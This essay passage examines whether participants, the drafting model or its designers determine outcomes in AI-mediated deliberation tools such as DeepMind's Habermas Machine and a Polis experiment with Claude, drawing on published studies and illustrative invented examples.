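In most of these systems, a model writes the options and designers have decided how it does so, even where participants can criticise or reject statements. One could plausibly argue that the participants, the model or the designers choose the outcome.

### A proposer who wants approval

Participants arguably choose the outcome, because their opinions are the input and the system has no policy of its own to promote. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, the town overspends only because the setter wants a bigger budget than the voters do. A setter who shared the median voter's ideal of 5 would propose 5 whatever the current budget was, and it would pass. This setter would have just as much control over the ballot, but the town would get the budget the median voter wants. The systems in this field are designed to produce statements that participants approve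 of, and Bakker and colleagues stress that they did not train theirs to adopt an opinion or persuade anyone of one.

However, a proposer who seeks the most approval may not propose what the median voter wants. In an invented example, five voters would ideally spend 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the current budget is 2. A proposal of 5, the median voter's ideal, wins four votes, because the voter at 3 prefers the current budget. A proposal of 3.5 wins all five. A proposer who wants as many yes votes as possible will choose 3.5 over 5, although 5 would win by 3 to 2 if both were on the ballot.

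The size of this gap depends on how the system measures approval. A system that looked for the draft most people could accept would behave like the proposer who picks 3.5. The Habermas Machine's simulated election compares drafts with each other, so it would pick 5 over 3.5 if both were in the same batch and its predictions were right. That gives it a better claim to be carrying out the participants' wishes, provided the generator writes the equivalent of 5.

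Participants' opinions affect the text. When Bakker and colleagues left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the text 0.47 points less than the others did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73).

But affecting a statement is easier than choosing it. Suppose someone's opinion about the city charge mentions people who work at night. If the system leaves that opinion out, the statement may lose a sentence about night workers and still propose the same £8 charge. The person would agree with it less, even though the policy was the same. The experiment measured agreement, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which leaving the opinion out changed the policy. It also doesn't show whether people influence the result mainly through what the generator reads or through preselection.

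Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that people who used the Habermas Machine felt most of the time that they had affected the final outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Participants may well have affected the wording, but they had no way of knowing which other statements the model could have given them.

### The range that the model fixes

One argument that the model chooses the outcome is that participants can choose only from the statements it writes. Under a minority veto, how often it writes each kind of statement also affects who can block what.

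The finding that 96 per cent of group statements fell within the range of their group's opinions is only weak evidence that the model wasn't imposing positions of its own, because the range across five people is usually wide. Suppose the model ignored the group and always wrote a statement at the midpoint of public opinion, with half the population on each side. The statement would fall outside a group's range only if all five members were on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × 0.5^5, or about 6 per cent. About 94 per cent of the model's statements would therefore still fall within the range.

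On questions where 80 per cent of people were on one side, a fixed text would fall within the group's range of opinion only 67 per cent of the time, so 96 per cent is still a respectable result. It shows that the machine rarely wrote statements more extreme than anyone in the group, but not that participants decided where in the range a statement would fall. There is better evidence for that in the finding that the first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to their number, because a fixed text would not lean towards each group's majority. Both results rely on a rough measure, the position of a text on an agree-disagree line. For participants' own texts, this position had a correlation of 0.64 with their ratings, which leaves more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

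Tessler and colleagues also tested whether a slant in the statements could change people's minds. In the virtual citizens' assembly, every group discussed the same nine questions, so the team could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. The team found some evidence that they did on five questions. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the prison population, and from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK.

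One possible explanation is that the same model wrote for every group and favoured one side. The team tested this by checking whether more members moved to the "agree" side when a larger share of the statements fell on that side of their group's median opinion. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). This is somewhat reassuring, but the data are consistent with both no effect and an effect twice as large as the estimate.

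More importantly, the test measured changes of opinion, and a slanted set of statements can decide a vote without changing anyone's opinion. If all four statements favour a charge, a statement favouring a charge will win even if no participant changes their mind, and the test would find no effect.

### What the designers settle beforehand

By the time participants start writing, the designers have already made many decisions. These are some of the ones that the two DeepMind teams made:

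| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Questions (2022) | The team wrote 152, had a model expand them to 3,500, and kept 2,922 after checking them |
| Training the generator (2022) | Statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7 |
| Training the predictor (2022) | Agreement ratings from UK participants who answered consistently |
| Drafts in each batch | 16 |
| Selection criterion | Highest average predicted agreement in 2022, a simulated election in 2024 |
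| Final vote | None in 2022, the Schulze method in 2024 |

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects most strongly to the first of these. He cites the political theorist Robert Dahl, who held that the members of a democratic association must have the exclusive opportunity to decide what goes on its agenda. Here the designers wrote the initial questions, a model generated more of them, and the designers removed any they thought might provoke extreme or offensive replies. One initial question was whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which may suggest that those taxes have already risen a lot. The list included horoscopes but, as Palomo Hernández points out, not the regulation of large technology companies, one of which owns DeepMind.

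The wording of a question can narrow the options more than preselection does. A ban on old diesel cars will probably not appear in any draft if organisers ask "Should the city charge drivers?", but it might appear in several if they ask "How should the city reduce traffic?" Palomo Hernández concedes that writing the questions is not strictly part of the Habermas Machine, and that participants could choose them. The objection is therefore to how DeepMind ran its experiments, and an organiser could address it without changing the software.

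Some of the designers' other choices may matter less than they seem to. Changing the welfare function, the formula that combines the predicted ratings, made no reliable difference to agreement in 2022, so designers probably could not have raised or lowered approval much that way.

Different statements could still have won. Suppose five people rate a statement proposing the charge at 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and a statement proposing the diesel ban at 7, 6, 6, 6 and 5. Both statements have an average rating of 6 and a lowest rating of 5. Choosing one over the other could therefore change the city's policy a great deal without changing approval, which is all the experiment measured.

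Unlike the participants and the model, the designers can also change how much power the others have. They can add "none of these" to the ballot, reserve a place for a statement written by a participant, or replace the generator. In principle, this gives them the strongest claim of the three to be choosing the outcome, though they may not know what their choices will lead to. A city council that runs a consultation with a commercial chatbot also shares the designer's role with the company that trained the chatbot.

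### How a model worded a town's consensus

It can be hard to tell whether a statement reflects the model's habits or its designers' instructions. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) examines an experiment by the developers of Polis. They took comments from a 2018 consultation on improving life in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and had Anthropic's Claude sort them into topics and summarise them. Then they asked Claude to use its summary to write new comments that were "likely to get consensus".

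Claude wrote six statements. One said that the community should push for better urban planning and transport because a more walkable and connected town would benefit everyone. Another said that people might disagree on some issues but all wanted a safe and thriving community. Most combined a sentence using "we" or "our" with a general remark about what is good for everyone.

Connor compares these with the ten residents' comments that had the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. Four of them were:

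| Residents' proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Keep developing the town centre and riverfront for recreation | 144 | 3 |
| Consider traffic when planning new developments | 656 | 20 |
| Have the city's utility company offer internet service to homes | 606 | 25 |
| Stop officials voting on projects they are connected to | 509 | 23 |

In all ten cases, at least 95 per cent of those who took a side agreed. Several of the comments were quite specific, so near-unanimous support on these subjects did not require vague wording.

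The residents mostly demanded action from the local government and its officials, while Claude's statements often made the community itself responsible. A council could welcome all six of Claude's statements without having to do anything. Connor warns that statements like these could create "illusions of consensus", in which a group believes it agrees but has agreed on nothing it could act on.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The residents' ten comments were the most popular of 896, whereas Claude wrote only six. The developers never put Claude's statements to a vote, in which residents might have rejected them as empty. Claude also may not be to blame for the vagueness. The developers chose to give it a summary that listed broad subjects such as traffic and public amenities, without street names or internet companies, and their prompt asked for consensus but not for detail.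 If they had given Claude the original comments and asked for concrete proposals, it might have mentioned Scottsville Road, as one resident did.

### Changing one part at a time

A substitution test could separate these influences. Researchers would collect opinions from 100 groups and run the whole process on them twice, with a different generator each time. The prompt, predictor and selection rule would stay the same, and each group would vote on both menus. Then they would keep the original menu and change the ballots, for example by having a different group from the same population rank its statements. Finally, they would keep the generator and change the prompt.

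After each change, people who didn't know which version they were reading would sort the winning statements by what they proposed, such as a charge, a ban, more buses or no action. The researchers would count how often the proposal changed, ignoring changes in wording. They would also need to run the original generator a second time, because the same model can write different drafts from the same opinions.

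The table gives invented results for two systems.

| What the researchers change | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but they run the generator again | 10% | 10% |
| The generator | 50% | 15% |
| The prompt | 40% | 15% |
| The ballots | 5% | 45% |

*Invented figures: share of 100 groups in which the winning statement proposes something different.*

In System A, the outcome depends mainly on which model writes the drafts and the instructions its designers give it. The voters seldom change more than the wording. In System B, replacing the model changes the outcome little more than chance would, while replacing the voters often leads to a different policy. Participants in both systems would go through the same steps, so nobody could tell the systems apart by watching a session.

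The statements on the menu limit how much voting can change the outcome. If people voted at random, each of four statements would be equally likely to win. On a menu of four different proposals, the winner would then change 75 per cent of the time. On a menu of three platitudes and one charge, if a platitude had originally won, the outcome would switch to the charge 25 per cent of the time. On a menu of four platitudes, the outcome would never change in substance. Comparing real ballots with these limits would show whether voters had little choice or had a choice and mostly agreed.

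The test could underestimate the model's influence. Companies train their models on much of the same text and often for similar kinds of approval, so two generators might both tend to avoid mentioning prices. Swapping one for the other would then change little, even though both were leaving the charge out of the statements people vote on. Researchers could reduce this risk by including a generator with a known difference, such as one trained to write only specific statements. A large effect would show that the choice of generator matters, but not which generator serves the group better.

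The 2022 experiments come close to the first half of this test, because Bakker and colleagues gave the same opinions to four versions of their system and had the same people rate the results. Replacing a prompted model with the fine-tuned generator raised agreement by 0.40 on the log-odds scale, and adding preselection raised it by a further 0.12. Giving the prompted model three examples to imitate made no reliable difference. By this measure, training the generator mattered about three times as much as selecting among its drafts. The measure is again agreement, which does not show how often the four versions proposed different things, though the two published statements on smoking bans show that they sometimes did.

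*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) compares newer models in a different role, as live facilitators of groups in a charity allocation task. Average consensus scores rose by 17 points with GPT-5 mini, 26 with Gemini 2.5 and 28 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of that difference arose because the groups with GPT-5 mini began closer to agreement. The final scores were 68, 71 and 72, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. These scores measure how far each group agreed, so they don't show whether a different facilitator would have led it to a different charity, which is what matters for who holds power over the outcome.

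### Writing, ranking and little else

Palomo Hernández would object to the Habermas Machine even if participants' votes often changed the winner. He counts only four times that participants act, twice to write and twice to evaluate statements, each time alone. In his view, this makes them political "patients" instead of agents, because their opinions feed a process that others run. They cannot argue with each other, challenge the procedure, or conclude that their positions are irreconcilable.

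His count leaves out the last choice, between the original winner and the revised statement. How often people act is also not a good measure of their power, since voters in a general election act once and can remove a government. His point about what participants cannot do is more serious. If five people talked face to face, one of them could say that the question was badly worded or that none of the drafts mentioned the price, and the others might take up the point. In the Habermas Machine, each person can make that complaint only to the generator, and only after the first vote.

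He also argues that the machine applies a utilitarian standard of fairness, meaning that it only maximises total satisfaction. This describes the 2022 system well, since it averaged predicted agreement, but it does not fit the ranked elections of 2024. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that his article draws only on what DeepMind has published, because the company had not made the tool available to the public.

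In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues address some of the concerns that Palomo Hernández and Connor raise, though they mention neither. They say that the statements such a system produces are proposals that participants can criticise, refine and finally approve or reject, and are not meant as binding policies. They accept that voters could feel poorly represented by the statements on offer, even if the system counts every vote fairly.

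They suggest several remedies. Ideally, the drafts as a whole would reflect the balance of majority and minority opinion in the group, and researchers could check this by measuring each draft's position. Participants could see the reward model's predictions of how they would rank the statements and correct any mistakes. The system could also propose concrete plans that no participant had suggested, perhaps deliberately provocative ones.

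Letting people correct their predicted rankings would give them back some power, since they could save a draft the model had wrongly expected them to dislike. But it would help only with drafts the generator had written, and participants would need to read more of them. Offering people the chance to reject the statements gives them less power than it suggests, because the published procedure always ends with one of the machine's statements. The choice of statement matters less if organisers really treat the statements as proposals, but a council that receives a single text about clean air will probably start its own discussion from that text. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for training and running such a system.

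### Human drafters set menus too

People who write statements for a group have the same kind of power. A facilitator who sums up a meeting in one paragraph chooses it over other possible summaries that the group never sees. On Polis, human moderators can submit their own statements for participants to vote on. In a New Zealand consultation on biodiversity, one moderator statement was that people should value native ecosystems for what they contribute to the world's biodiversity, which is about as hard to disagree with as anything Claude wrote for Bowling Green.

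The 2024 comparison suggests that human mediators put more of their own opinions into the statements than the Habermas Machine did. Outside raters judged the mediators' statements more likely to represent the writer's individual opinion (p = 0.028). There was no reliable difference in the raters' judgments of whether the statements summarised opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The mediators were randomly chosen participants with some training, so a professional facilitator might have done better. In an exploratory analysis, group members' opinions converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won as they did with the machine.

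A model could still have more influence overall because it writes for every group. Suppose 100 groups each have their own mediator, and each mediator shifts the group's statement by 0.2 in one direction or the other on a scale from −1 to 1. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the average statement will typically be off by about 0.02. A model that shifts every statement by 0.05 in the same direction is only a quarter as biased as each mediator, but the average will be off by 0.05, so the overall result is less fair. These numbers are invented, and the mediators' shifts would cancel less if they came from similar backgrounds.

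People may also find it harder to object to a model than to a person. If a neighbour with strong views on parking writes the summary, everyone knows what bias to look for. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that participants who see a machine's statements as neutral may examine them less critically. They might settle on wording that leaves the underlying conflict unresolved. Tessler and colleagues suggest that human facilitators could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. Participants would then have someone to question, but that person would control which options they see.

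Organisers can test the model far more easily than they can test a human mediator. They can run it again on the same opinions with a new prompt, read the discarded drafts, and count how many proposed a charge. A mediator who has already written one summary can't approach the same opinions afresh, and may not remember or want to say what they left out.
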